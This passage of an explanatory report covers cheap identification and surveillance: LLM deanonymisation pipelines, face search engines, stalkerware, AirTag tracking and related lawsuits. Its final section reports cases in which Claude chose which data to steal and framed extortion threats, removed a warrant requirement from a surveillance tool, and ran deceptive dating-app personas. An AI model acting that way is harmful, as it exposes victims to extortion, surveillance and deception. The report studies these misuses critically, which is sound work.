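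1. Extract: a language model reads a person's posts and summarises whatever might help to identify them, such as work, interests and stray personal details.
2. Search: software turns each summary into a list of numbers, much as face recognition turns a face into a template, and shortlists the profiles whose numbers are closest.
3. Reason: a language model compares the shortlisted profiles with the target and picks the likeliest match, or none.
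4. Calibrate: the system rates its confidence in each match and reports only those above a chosen level, which works like the match threshold in a shop.

The main test started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence level set so that 99% of the reported matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the true matches. A classical method adapted from the Netflix study found 0.1%. The system found 4.4% with only its first two stages, so most of the gain came from the third.

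The advantage also held up as the number of accounts grew. When set so that 90% of its matches were correct, the system found 68.3% of people among 1,000 accounts and 55.2% among 89,000. Extrapolating this trend to a million accounts gives about 45%, though that is far more accounts than the team tested.

Lermen and colleagues think the models find the same clues a good investigator would, but at lower cost. They are pessimistic about preventing such identification at the source, because each stage looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. *How AI companies' usage policies draw the line* covers the contract terms that forbid unmasking people.

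### How far the results carry over

The researchers say that the people in the Hacker News tests were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users, and that the recall figures may overstate how well the method would work in practice. Someone who links to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to stay anonymous, and has probably written freely about employers and projects for years. Those details remain after the names are deleted.

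They tried to get around this by splitting individual Reddit users' comments in two and having the system match the halves. In one version, the halves were at least a year apart. The system correctly matched about a third of 5,000 users, and 99% of the matches it made were correct. In another, it matched people's comments in a general film forum with their comments in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films, and at the same precision it found only 2.8%. Splitting has its own bias, because both halves come from one account, and a person with a secret second account may write quite differently there.

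The test closest to a real case used interviews with scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The team ran its agent on the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent proposed names for 11 of them, and the researchers checked these by hand and judged nine correct. That success rate of 27% is far below the Hacker News figure, and outsiders cannot fully confirm it.

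The team argues that the rate of wrong guesses, at least, does transfer from the test profiles to ordinary users. It sees no reason why a system that abstains when it should would make more mistakes on them, and concludes that any name the system gives is likely to be correct in any setting.

I would expect that conclusion to hold for the strict system and not for the agent.

 

If real users were ten times harder to find but the number of wrong names stayed the same, the LinkedIn system's precision would fall only from 99% to about 91%. The agent would correctly identify about 23 people instead of 226 and still name 25 wrong ones, so more than half of its answers would be wrong. An amateur with an off-the-shelf agent is closer to the second case, and each wrong answer can attribute one person's confessions to someone else.

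The base-rate problem that affects shop alerts returns here too. In the main test every target did have an account to find, but most people on LinkedIn have never posted on Hacker News. If π is the share of targets who have a matching account, Lermen and colleagues give the precision as

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR).

TPR is the share of findable people the system matches correctly, FMR is the share of findable people it matches to the wrong account, and FPIR is how often it names somebody when there is no match to find. If TPR is 45%, FMR is 0.5%, FPIR is 1% and only one target in a hundred has an account, precision is about 31%. An operator can avoid this by requiring more confidence before accepting a match. In the Reddit test, the system could still find about 9% of findable users at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 had a match. Someone who wants to know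 about one particular person has less reason to be so strict.

### Face search engines

PimEyes is a face search engine open to anyone. A user uploads a photograph, ticks some boxes to accept the terms, and within seconds gets similar faces from around the web with links to the pages where they appear. Those pages often include a name. Köver (2026) reports in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* that German users pay €32.90 a month for up to 75 searches a day, or about one and a half cents per search if they use the full allowance.

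PimEyes' home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, presents the service as a way to find where your own pictures appear and advertises "99.5% Search Accuracy". Like Facewatch's 99.98%, the figure means little on its own. At the one-in-ten-million error rate used earlier for shops, a search through a billion faces would return about 100 wrong people along with any correct matches. The user then has to choose among them, usually with no training and often with a strong wish to find somebody.

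A wrong choice is particularly serious on services marketed for checking whether someone has a criminal past. FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search* invites users to "Find People Online by Photo" and to check a new acquaintance against millions of faces from mugshots, sex offender registers and crime news. At the same assumed error rate, an innocent person compared with five million such faces would have about a 40% chance of falsely matching at least one of them. The service can also help expose romance scammers, many of whom use stolen pictures, by showing that the photo in a dating profile belongs to someone else.

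These services can also leak data. Arntz (2026), in *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service*, reports that a researcher found an open database of 9 million face images belonging to ClarityCheck, which helps customers look people up.

Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet or from surveillance footage. Köver thinks PimEyes very probably falls under the ban. Germany did not appoint an authority to enforce the ban until the summer of 2026, when it chose the Federal Network Agency. By October the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes and would not say whether it was investigating.

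Data protection law has done no better. In July 2020, someone complained about PimEyes to Hamburg's data protection authority. More than five years later, the authority closed the case after sending the company an information letter, although it considered the service unlawful, according to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*. Its reason was that PimEyes appeared to be in Dubai and did not answer enquiries. The company had earlier given addresses in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize. The complainant sued the authority on 30 April 2026 (kantorkel 2026, *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance*). noyb, an Austrian privacy group that supports the claim, argues that the authority could freeze the company's money in Europe, order its European suppliers to delete data, or act against its managing director personally. None of these measures is certain to work, but without them a company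 can evidently escape a regulator by changing its stated address.

PimEyes' terms say that users may search only for themselves. In a letter to the company, Senator Blackburn's office objected that this rule shifts responsibility from the software to its users and means little without enforcement. The letter came out of a dispute about people unmasking immigration officers, which *Private watching as a check on power* covers, but the objection applies to searches for anyone. A service that can find one face among billions could also check that the user is the person in the photograph, since one-to-one matching is easier. This would require collecting a live picture of every customer, which would reduce their privacy, but far less than letting anyone search for anyone does.

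### Glasses and photographs

In 2024, two Harvard students wore smart glasses on a train, looked at strangers, and got their names, home addresses and relatives on a phone before the next stop, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026). CaraComp sells face recognition software, so it has an interest in making the technology sound impressive. The students combined a camera, a face search service and the websites of data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell personal details. The demonstration shows that this combination can work, but not how often it fails or names the wrong person.

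CaraComp describes each of the three parts as legal on its own. That may be true in much of the United States, but the EU's ban on scraped face databases applies to the second part. The glasses matter mainly because they give people much less warning. People notice a phone pointed at them and may object or turn away, but the glasses have only a small recording light, which the wearer can easily cover. Fixed home cameras are starting to identify people too, and *Who should answer for harm: users, venues, makers and platforms* covers the face recognition feature on Amazon's Ring doorbells.

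A photograph can reveal where it was taken even if it shows no face. In 2023 Stanford researchers published PIGEON, a model trained on street images to guess where a picture was taken. More than 40% of its guesses were within 25 kilometres of the correct location, and it beat one of the world's best players of GeoGuessr, a game with the same task. By 2025 people were using general chatbots to locate their holiday pictures for fun, so the task no longer required a specialised system. Street scenes are easier to locate than indoor pictures, and a guess within 25 kilometres won't identify someone's home, but it may be enough to tell a violent man which city his former wife has moved to. A few pictures with known places and times can reveal more. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

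### Does a lower price create a new wrong?

PimEyes' defence to the senator was that it indexes content anyone can already see. People who think cheap identification is wrong anyway can argue as follows:

1. People rely on the cost of finding and connecting information about them when they decide what to say and where to go.
2. That reliance is reasonable and protects things they value.
3. The cost keeps away most of those who would otherwise look.
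4. Cheap tools remove the cost without making any single fact more public.
5. Removing a protection that people reasonably rely on wrongs them, unless they agree or there is a good enough reason.
6. So cheap identification can wrong people even when every fact about them was already public.

The first premise is easy to accept. People discuss their health in crowded restaurants because they expect strangers at the next table to forget. One could object to the second that reliance stops being reasonable once everyone knows about the tools, and Lermen and colleagues advise users not to count on a pseudonym. But if that objection were right, a company could abolish any protection just by announcing that it had done so. The advice also comes too late for someone whose 2014 posts about an illness are still online.

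Nobody has measured how many people the effort and expense once deterred, so the third premise rests on common sense. It is plausible for a bored colleague but doubtful for an obsessed former partner. The prices above are good evidence for the fourth premise, but face search engines also create a template for every face they collect. Those templates were never public, so for these services the claim that the information was already public is partly false.

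Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. Ordinary search engines also made public information much easier to find, and few people think Google wrongs everybody it indexes. Defenders of the argument have to say that the benefits of general search justify this but the benefits of being able to name any stranger do not.

A woman writes about her divorce on a forum under a pseudonym. In one case, a detective reads her posts for a week, compares them with local news and professional directories, and gives a client her name. In another, anyone can get her name in a minute for a few dollars. The sources and facts are the same in both cases, so if all that matters is that the information was public, they should trouble us equally.

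AI agents make her more likely to be exposed, even though no fact about her has changed. A week of a detective's time costs so much that only someone with a strong motive, such as an opponent in a lawsuit, will pay for it. For a few dollars, her students, her neighbours and her ex-husband's new girlfriend might all be tempted. A detective can also refuse the job, and she can sue one who behaves badly. Because a detective works on one person at a time, naming 1,000 members of the forum would take nearly 20 years, whereas agents at the 2026 price would attempt all of them for $4,000 at most.

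Under contextual integrity, by contrast, the detective may have wronged her too, by passing on what she wrote in the forum to someone she never meant to tell, and the cheap tool lets far more people commit the same wrong.

Cost was never a fair filter on who could identify strangers. A rich man could pay to have his critics followed, while a nurse could not afford to check whether the man she met online was a fraud. Lower prices help the nurse, so they are not wrong in themselves. They do create a much larger risk, and the wrong lies in selling the means to name anyone to buyers whose purpose nobody checks. The nurse does not need a service that can name anyone, because she only has to know whether the pictures belong to the man who sent them.

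### Who is most exposed

People who write more online are easier to identify. In the film experiment, at 90% precision, the system identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who has spent years in an online support group, answering newcomers with details of their own life, is like the users who had mentioned ten or more films.

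The harm from being identified depends on who is looking. In 2016, members of a Russian message board used FindFace, a service that matched photographs to profiles on the social network VKontakte, to identify women who had sold sex or appeared in pornography. Some contacted the women's families and friends. This was a single episode, but it took only an early tool and a group of bored strangers, the kind of people whom the effort of identifying someone used to deter.

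The risk to dissidents is more speculative. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could link pseudonymous accounts to activists and journalists, but they did not test this. A state that badly wanted to identify one critic could always afford an investigator, so cheap tools probably matter more for minor critics, who were not previously worth the expense.

The best evidence concerns people who have left abusive partners. The legal scholars Chinmayi Sharma, Thomas Kadri and Sam Adler interviewed a woman they call Ella, whose former partner stalked her, at least once while armed. The police and the courts did not protect her adequately. She stopped using the internet, moved, and changed her name and career, but he could still find her because data brokers sell up-to-date addresses very cheaply. The scholars also report that some victims do not vote because they fear putting their address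 on the electoral roll.

Ella's case involves brokers, not face search or language models, and interviews cannot show how many people are in her position. But her case does show that the price of finding someone matters again after every move, because a stalker who had to hire a detective each time might eventually run out of money. Face search would add another way to find her, since she could change her name and her job but not her face.

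## Stalkerware and covert tracking

Ella's former partner could buy her new address each time she moved. An abuser who can get hold of the victim's phone may not have to search for her, because an app on it can report where she is, whom she calls and what she types. Maier, Tanczer and Klausner paid between €23.28 and €59.99 each for eleven such apps for their 2025 paper, *Surveillance Disguised as Protection*.

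The person doing the tracking is usually someone the victim knows. He may live with her and may have paid for the phone, which makes consent harder to establish than it is at a shop entrance.

### What counts as stalkerware

Stalkerware is commercial software that lets one person secretly monitor another's device. The Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Information for tech companies* gives a stricter definition, which security companies, survivor groups and digital rights organizations agreed on together. The software must be available directly to individuals. It must let someone monitor another person's device remotely without that person's consent and without "explicit, persistent notification", in a way that may facilitate abuse or stalking. The Coalition tells security companies to flag an app that does any of the following:

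- advertises itself as a way to spy on people secretly
- can track, record or remotely control a device without the user's continuous consent or knowledge
- can collect sensitive data, such as location, call logs or passwords, and send it elsewhere without that consent or knowledge
- helps the spying along, for example by hiding, using a misleading name or resisting removal

According to the Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Defining the Problem of Stalkerware*, vendors sell most stalkerware as something legitimate, such as parental-control or anti-theft software. An app's advertising can therefore be evidence that it is stalkerware, but legitimate-looking advertising is not evidence that it is safe.

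Parental-control apps are the hardest to tell apart from stalkerware because many have both legitimate and abusive uses. Maier and colleagues compared 20 Android apps from the Google Play store with 20 available only from vendors' websites. None of the store apps disguised itself, but 17 of the website apps did. Every store app had functions of little use for spying on an adult, such as screen-time limits or content filters, while five of the website apps had none. Twelve of the website apps advertised that they could monitor dating apps such as Tinder, whose users must be at least 18.

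Eight of the 20 also matched published lists of technical traces that stalkerware leaves. So did three of the store apps, including the family location service Life360, which has more than 100 million downloads. A match is therefore a reason to look more closely at an app, but it doesn't prove that the app is stalkerware.

Other kinds of monitoring differ from stalkerware in who can buy them or in what the monitored person can see. Makers of state spyware sell to governments, and their products often break into a phone remotely. Employee-monitoring software can record much the same things as stalkerware, but an employer can tell staff about it. Shared-location features normally show both people that sharing is on and let either stop it, although a controlling partner may not accept the other's decision to stop.

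In *Thwart Me If You Can*, Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) examined 8,428 samples of Android stalkerware to see what data the software collected. The data included location, text messages, call logs, contacts, call recordings, calendar entries, keystrokes and social media activity. Some products go further. One SpyFone app let the buyer take pictures and turn on the microphone remotely.

The app typically has a name that makes it look like part of the phone's own software. It sends the data it collects to the vendor, and the buyer logs in to the vendor's website to view it. The vendor therefore holds private messages and photographs of people who have never heard of it. Three of the 20 apps from vendors' websites sent sensitive data without encryption, and half had no privacy policy that covered the app.

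### Owner, account holder and user

Three people may have some claim over a phone: the owner, who bought it; the account holder, who controls the passwords and the contract; and the user, who carries it and has conversations on it. The owner can authorize changes to the phone as property, but that doesn't mean the user has agreed to be watched. The Coalition does not accept physical access, an unlocked screen or a correct password as the user's consent.

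Monitoring is covert if the user does not know it is happening, even if they once agreed to it. The Coalition asks for persistent notification because a partner may agree to an app and, two years later, have forgotten it is there. A person can also know about the monitoring without having agreed to it. Jadhav and colleagues point out that an abuser can take the phone away to reinstall the app, or force the victim to do it.

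The Coalition's definition requires both a lack of consent and a lack of notification, so read literally, it leaves out that last victim if the app displays a permanent notice. Its criteria for flagging apps are wider, since a lack of either is enough. Consent matters more than secrecy in judging the person doing the watching.

| Phone | Owner | Account holder | User | Who can agree to monitoring |
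|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift from an abusive partner | Abuser | Usually the abuser | Partner | Only the partner |
| 7-year-old's phone | Parent | Parent | Child | The parent, for the child |
| 17-year-old's phone | Parent | Often the teenager | Teenager | Disputed |
| Work phone | Employer | Employer | Worker | The worker, though the law mostly relies on notice |

Giving a victim a phone with stalkerware already installed is a documented tactic of abusers. Paying for the phone gives the abuser no right to what the partner says on it. Under the American wiretap law, consent must come from a party to the conversation, not from the phone's owner. Secretly collecting someone's location is not wiretapping and may have to be prosecuted under another law, such as a stalking law.

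A parent can decide on monitoring for a 7-year-old and has little reason to hide the app from a child that age. Hiding it mostly keeps other adults from noticing it. This matters after a separation, because abusers have also given victims' children phones with stalkerware to monitor the home of the parent who left.

The 17-year-old is the difficult case. Parents who want secrecy can argue that a teenager who knows about an app will get round it, and that an adult who is grooming a child will tell the child to remove it, but a parent does not need a disguised app to prevent removal. Fifteen of the 20 store apps used an Android permission that makes them harder to uninstall, and all of them were visible. Secrecy adds access to things a teenager would keep off the phone if they knew about the app. A parent with good grounds to suspect grooming may need that access for a few weeks, but a parent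 who is merely anxious does not, and a 17-year-old's friends, and perhaps a doctor, expect to speak to them in confidence.

Shops in some countries have to pass a similar test of necessity, but families rarely do, partly because of the household exemption in European data protection law. Secretly reading an adult partner's messages probably does not qualify. The vendor cannot use the exemption, because selling surveillance is its business.

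An employer owns the work phone and controls the account, but the worker may carry it home and call a spouse on it. In Europe, employers generally have to tell staff what they monitor, with narrow exceptions such as an investigation into suspected crime. Consent is a weak basis for monitoring here, as it is between landlords and tenants. Managing a work phone with software that staff know about is ordinary administration. If the employer secretly uses that software to record evening calls, the worker is in much the same position as the partner who received the gift.

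### How many people stalkerware affects

Nobody knows, and the available figures differ enormously because they count different things.

Antivirus companies count the phones on which their own products find stalkerware. Kaspersky, which sells detection software and co-founded the Coalition, found it on the phones of 27,798 users in 2018 and 37,532 in 2019, according to NNEDV's *The National Network to End Domestic Violence Joins Launch of Coalition*. Kaspersky's *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don’t recognize it* (2026) gives more than 34,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined, and 127,000 over five years. The average therefore fell from about 31,000 a year in the three years before 2024 to about 17,000 a year in 2024 and 2025.

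That looks like a fall of nearly half, but the number of phones running Kaspersky's software may have changed too. The United States banned the company from selling there in 2024. Russia, Brazil and India have the most detections, perhaps largely because many of its customers live there. An abuser can also switch off security software before installing the app, and most of the vendors that Maier and colleagues tested advised buyers to weaken the phone's own protection. The counts are a reliable minimum but a poor guide to the trend, so they neither support nor refute the claim in NNEDV's *A Preventive Win for Survivor Safety* that stalkerware has become more common since 2021.

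Kaspersky also surveyed 7,600 people in 2026, in countries from Austria to the United States. About 8.5%, roughly 650 people, said they had experienced digital stalking. If the same share applied to Britain's 55 million adults, more than 4.6 million would be victims. But digital stalking covers far more than stalkerware. The headline finding, that nearly half of adults had suffered "tech-enabled abuse" in a year, is broader still, since the most common forms were hurtful blocking or exclusion (16.7%) and rude messages (15.1%). Surveys are particularly weak at measuring covert monitoring, because people who haven't detected it will answer no, while others suspect an app that isn't there.

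Maier and colleagues list breaches of vendors' customer data that revealed more than 60,000 registered users at one vendor, 130,000 accounts across two others, and almost 2.4 million email addresses at mSpy in May 2024. These figures suggest a much larger market than the antivirus counts do. But an email address may belong to a parent, or to someone who made an enquiry and never installed anything, so the number of victims can't be determined from the leaks.

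Clinics for survivors of abuse, such as the Clinic to End Tech Abuse at Cornell Tech in New York, examine people's phones and accounts with them. They can find surveillance that no scanner would flag. Often the abuser knows a password or still shares a family account. The clinics see only people who have recognized a problem and found help, so their cases are better evidence of abusers' methods than of how common the surveillance is.

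Academic tests of stalkerware show what the software can do but don't measure how often people use it. Jadhav and colleagues found little evidence that changes to Android had made stalkerware less capable. Google restricted access to phone numbers in Android 11, for example, yet 136 of the 335 samples built for that version or later still logged calls. The study's samples end in December 2022, before Android 14 brought stricter controls that the researchers expected to have a significant effect.

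Detection helps only if the victim can act on it safely. Deleting the app can alert the abuser, and Jadhav and colleagues cite research suggesting that stalkers may escalate when their methods fail. The Coalition therefore advises security companies to explain clearly what they have found and let the user decide whether to remove it. Kaspersky recommends contacting a support organization from a different, trusted device before removing anything.

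### The SpyFone ban

The FTC alleged in 2021 that Scott Zuckerman and his company Support King, trading as SpyFone, had sold secret monitoring apps without taking reasonable steps to ensure that buyers used them lawfully. The apps appeared on the phone as "System Service". In August 2018 an intruder got into the company's server and obtained data on about 2,200 people, including photographs, audio recordings and locations. Zuckerman told customers that the company was working with data security firms and would coordinate with the police, but according to the complaint it did neither.

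Zuckerman and the company settled. Under the order, which became final in December 2021, neither may offer, promote, sell or advertise any surveillance app, service or business. SecurityWeek's *FTC Bans SpyFone From Surveillance Business for Selling Stalkerware* reports that they also had to delete the illegally collected data and inform the owners of the monitored phones. Any other Zuckerman business that collects personal information online must have a security programme, with an outside assessment every two years.

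SpyFone advertised its apps for monitoring children and "employees or other consenting adults", but the FTC still brought a case against it, based on what the apps did and how little the company did to prevent abuse. A vendor therefore cannot avoid this kind of charge just by changing its advertising.

In June 2025 Zuckerman asked the FTC to lift the order or exempt his new businesses. His *Petition to Reopen and Vacate or Modify FTC Consent Order* (2025) put his legal fees and other costs at more than $300,000. He argued that SpyFone had closed, that his other ventures were unrelated to it, and that the order no longer served any purpose.

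On 5 December 2025 the FTC refused to reopen the order. Reopening an order requires a change in the facts or the law, or a showing that the public interest demands it. SpyFone's closure did not count as such a change, because the ban was meant to close it. The FTC also found that Zuckerman's arguments contradicted each other. The duties would cost almost nothing if the new businesses collected no personal data, and would be justified if they did. Assessors had found that the businesses collected a good deal of it. Zuckerman had also failed to comply with the order in three of the previous four years.

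About 21 of the 27 public comments opposed the petition. Of the six in favour, one came from Zuckerman and two from his close friends. EPIC, an American privacy group, objected that relaxing the order would embolden other sellers (*FTC Denies Stalkerware CEO’s Attempt to Evade Consent Decree*, 2025).

This comes close to accountability in Bovens's full sense. The FTC questioned Zuckerman, judged the conduct, imposed consequences and kept checking for years. The order also binds Zuckerman personally, so opening a company under another name would not get around it.

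### Criminal cases

Prosecutors have rarely charged anyone for selling stalkerware. *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* (Smalley) reports that Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale, pleaded guilty in January 2026. In a video, Fleming promoted the app for checking on a spouse and promised that "they won't be able to see it". The app's website warned customers not to break the law while advertising how easily they could spy on partners and employees without consent.

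Fleming sold the software from 2017 to 2022, according to heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court*. Fleming was sentenced to a $5,000 fine and supervised release, with no prison time beyond one day already served. The fine is roughly the income from 200 sales at the lowest price that Maier and colleagues paid. In the only earlier case, in 2014, the maker of StealthGenie was fined $500,000 and received no prison sentence, according to CyberScoop.

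Homeland Security investigators looked at more than 100 stalkerware companies from June 2021, so more prosecutions may follow, but proving the crime is difficult. Fleming admitted selling a device knowing that its primary use would be to secretly intercept communications, and few sellers now say so on video. Maier and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the StealthGenie case led some vendors to stop advertising to people with "cheating partners" and to promote monitoring children and employees instead.

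### App stores and advertisements

Google banned stalkerware from its Play store in October 2020, and the store's rules also forbid apps from disguising themselves. All 20 store apps that Maier and colleagues tested complied with the rule against disguise. Yet 79% of the samples that Jadhav and colleagues studied first appeared after 2020. Vendors can distribute Android apps from their own websites, where a store's rules do not apply.

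Apple controls what people can install on an iPhone more tightly and has staff review apps, but the review can fail. The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026) reports that UltraMob, spyware disguised as a support app, stayed in the store for six months and targeted Italian users before Apple removed it.

Since August 2020, Google has also barred advertisements for products meant to track someone without authorization, but it exempts products for parents to monitor their underage children. A vendor can therefore advertise the same software by addressing parents. Advertising bans don't remove vendors from search results either. Maier and colleagues searched Google with phrases that a worried parent might use and found 44 Android monitoring apps that were not in the Play store.

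The people being watched can enforce neither these rules nor AI companies' usage policies. *How AI companies' usage policies draw the line* covers those policies' clauses on monitoring.

### Location tags that warn the person tracked

In 2021 Apple launched the AirTag, a coin-sized tag for finding lost keys or luggage. Stalkers could slip one into someone's bag or car. Unlike the makers of stalkerware, Apple built in warnings for people carrying someone else's tag.

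A tag does not need its own GPS. It broadcasts an identifier over Bluetooth, with a range of up to 100 metres, and phones that pick it up report their own position, which the tag's owner sees on a map. According to *A Tale of Three Location Trackers* (2025), iPhones do this for AirTags without their users having to opt in, while Samsung's and Tile's tags rely on phones whose users have opted in.

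The warnings use the same signal. If a phone keeps detecting a tag that is away from its owner, the phone displays a message such as "AirTag Found Moving With You". The tag also chirps when someone moves it after a long enough separation from its owner. Google brought the alerts to Android in August 2023, and Apple and Google published a joint specification for them in May 2024.

In *Will our Colleagues Detect the AirTag?*, Gerhardt, Fassl and Krombholz (2024) gave AirTags to 50 colleagues at a German research institute to carry for up to two days. All 25 people with iPhones received an alert, but only 14 of the 25 with Android phones did. Because the samples are small, the true alert rate could plausibly be as low as about 89% for iPhones and between 37% and 73% for Android phones. The Android phones also ran software from before the joint specification, so later versions may do better.

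The median wait for an alert on an iPhone was four hours, and the longest was 24. Most people received the alert after arriving home. Gerhardt and colleagues describe the delay as a deliberate choice to avoid false alarms about tags belonging to other people, such as passengers on the same train. But once the person is home, the stalker has the address. This matters less when the stalker is an ex-partner who already knows it, but for someone like Ella, who has moved to get away, her new address is what she most needs to keep secret.

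The researchers had checked everyone's settings beforehand. Otherwise, many participants would have received no warning, because they had turned off Bluetooth, location services or notifications for unrelated reasons. Warnings may also be less reliable for couples who live together, because a tag that returns to its owner every evening appears to be a stranger's for less of the time.

In another experiment, 19 people unknowingly carried a disguised AirTag. *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking* (Gerhardt and Fassl, 2025) reports that most received an alert within a day, but those with less technical knowledge often responded ineffectively. One person suggested switching off their phone, which has no effect on the tag. The alert does not state that somebody may be stalking the recipient. *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection* (Gerhardt, Fassl and colleagues) found that many people ignored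 it, and that many struggled to hear the chirp when asked to find a tag hidden in a car boot.

Apple could easily make the wording clearer. Speeding up alerts is harder, because faster alerts would produce more false alarms, and people who see many false alarms stop reading them. Alerts also reveal to a thief that a stolen bag contains a tag. *Unwanted Tracking Alerts in iOS and Android* expresses doubt that anyone can resolve this conflict between stopping thieves and stopping stalkers. Even so, a tag that usually warns the person carrying it is far better for them than an app designed to stay hidden.

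### The lawsuits against Apple

In December 2022, people who said stalkers had used AirTags to follow them sued Apple in California. According to Law & Crime, there were 38 plaintiffs by March 2024, when a ruling let three of them proceed with negligence and product-liability claims. In March 2026 the judge, Vince Chhabria, refused to certify three nationwide classes, according to *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag ‘Stalking’ Victims Suing Apple* (Mealey's, 2026). State laws differ, and so do the facts of each stalking case.

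The plaintiffs could still sue separately, and more than 30 people have done so, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026). Their complaints cite more than 40,000 reports of stalking that Apple received between April 2021 and April 2024. Nobody has verified each report, and the total does not show what share of AirTags stalkers use. The internal documents are more damaging, because in them the company accepted that its safeguards would "deter as opposed to prevent" misuse and that it should have consulted domestic abuse organizations before launch.

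Later suits allege that alerts never arrived. An Oregon woman says her ex-boyfriend taped an AirTag under her car, where an inspection found it on 6 January (Sellers, *Oregon woman sues Apple over ‘AirTag stalking claims*, 2026). She claims that all the safeguards failed, according to AppleInsider's *AirTag stalking victim says iPhone didn't warn her, so she's suing Apple* (2026).

A lawsuit from October 2026 concerns who counts as an iPhone's user. AppleInsider's *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled* (2026) describes a complaint that anyone with the phone's passcode, which abusive partners often know, can switch off its tracking alerts. The Coalition's rule that a password does not amount to consent suggests a simple change, such as reminding the user from time to time that the alerts are off. *Who should answer for harm: users, venues, makers and platforms*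 discusses how far makers should pay for what buyers do with their products.

### Stalkers who used chatbots

Court cases have documented a few stalkers who used chatbots. James Florence, a Massachusetts man, agreed in early 2025 to plead guilty to cyberstalking. According to federal prosecutors, he had set up chatbots that impersonated a university professor and invited men to her home address. In December 2025 a federal indictment in Pittsburgh accused a podcaster of stalking at least 11 women. Prosecutors allege that the defendant treated ChatGPT as a therapist and that the chatbot encouraged the behaviour.

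The chatbot does not appear to have found or followed anyone in either case. It served as a disguise in one and as a sympathetic listener in the other, and a few prosecutions cannot show how common either use is.

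## AI agents that act for one person or a small organization

An AI agent could do more of a stalker's work than a chatbot could, because it can search the web, run programs and send messages. A person can delegate the work by setting a goal and letting the agent choose the steps. If someone tells an agent to find out all it can about a neighbour, the agent chooses the sources, decides how many searches to run and judges whether it has found the right person. Someone who asks a chatbot which public registers exist, and then searches them, still makes most of the decisions.

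### What delegation adds to watching

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bans accounts it catches misusing them and publishes reports on the worst cases. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Many of the users worked for governments, but their methods show what an agent adds to identification and tracking, whoever uses it.

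AI agents also make monitoring more persistent. A group in Hunan, China, that included two undergraduates ran 13 agents on a schedule to collect material from American military and government websites, and parts of the operation kept going while its owners were away. Similarly, a jealous ex-partner who gets tired of checking someone's accounts, or has to go to work, can have an agent check them every hour for a year.

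Agents also increase the scale of surveillance. A Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit that once employed many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

AI agents also supply skills the user lacks. A user who knew no Arabic spent several days trying to recruit informants in Syria. Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived.

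Finally, agents add distance between what the user intends and what happens. In several of the break-ins, the hackers set a general goal, such as getting data out of a group of targets, and often did not understand the systems their agents were working in. Under Bovens's account of accountability, an actor must explain its own conduct. A user who never saw the steps cannot explain them, but can still be asked why they set that goal, what limits they gave the agent and whether they checked the result. *Who should answer for harm: users, venues, makers and platforms* covers who is liable.

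### Deliberate misuse by one person or a small group

In the case closest to private surveillance, a French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political aims) working alone in spring 2026 targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. According to Anthropic, the hacktivist tracked 42 organizations and broke into at least 14. The stolen data included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, came from one campaign platform.

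The hacktivist then used Claude to build a search engine that combined this material with databases from earlier leaks. The combined data ran to tens of millions of rows and included health identifiers and information from breaches of justice systems. The search engine went online anonymously and let visitors look up people linked to the targeted political movement by name. A watchlist this large and detailed would once have needed a team of programmers and analysts.

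The person chose the cause and the targets, and ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen access keys belonging to other AI customers. Claude wrote and debugged much of the software. Agents surveyed the targets, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. Across all its hacking cases, Anthropic found that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, namely whom to attack, how to profit and whether the results were good enough.

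In 2025, an extortionist delegated more of the work to Claude. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* reports that the campaign hit at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude chose which data to take, analysed the victims' finances to set the ransoms and worked out how to frame the threats psychologically. The criminal could therefore tailor threats to a hospital without reading its files.

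A consultant in Mali used Claude to do most of the engineering on a national surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform was built to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. One component writes a dossier on any phone number, and Claude removed that component's warrant requirement at the consultant's request. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the platform, which runs on the agency's own computers with other models.

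Companies can also misuse agents. An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, the apps used more than 4,700 invented personas to talk with at least 25,000 people.

Anthropic selected these cases because they were the most notable, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary misuse looks like. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarizes broader data on 832 misuse accounts. About 67% of them used AI to write malware, and only 6.5%, or some 54 accounts, used it to help them move through a network they had already broken into. The firm adds that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that more capable criminals may choose open-source ones to avoid detection. Anthropic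 also has some interest in how its reports present misuse, because it sells both the models and the assurance that it polices them, although much of what it reports here is unflattering to it.

### Careless deployment

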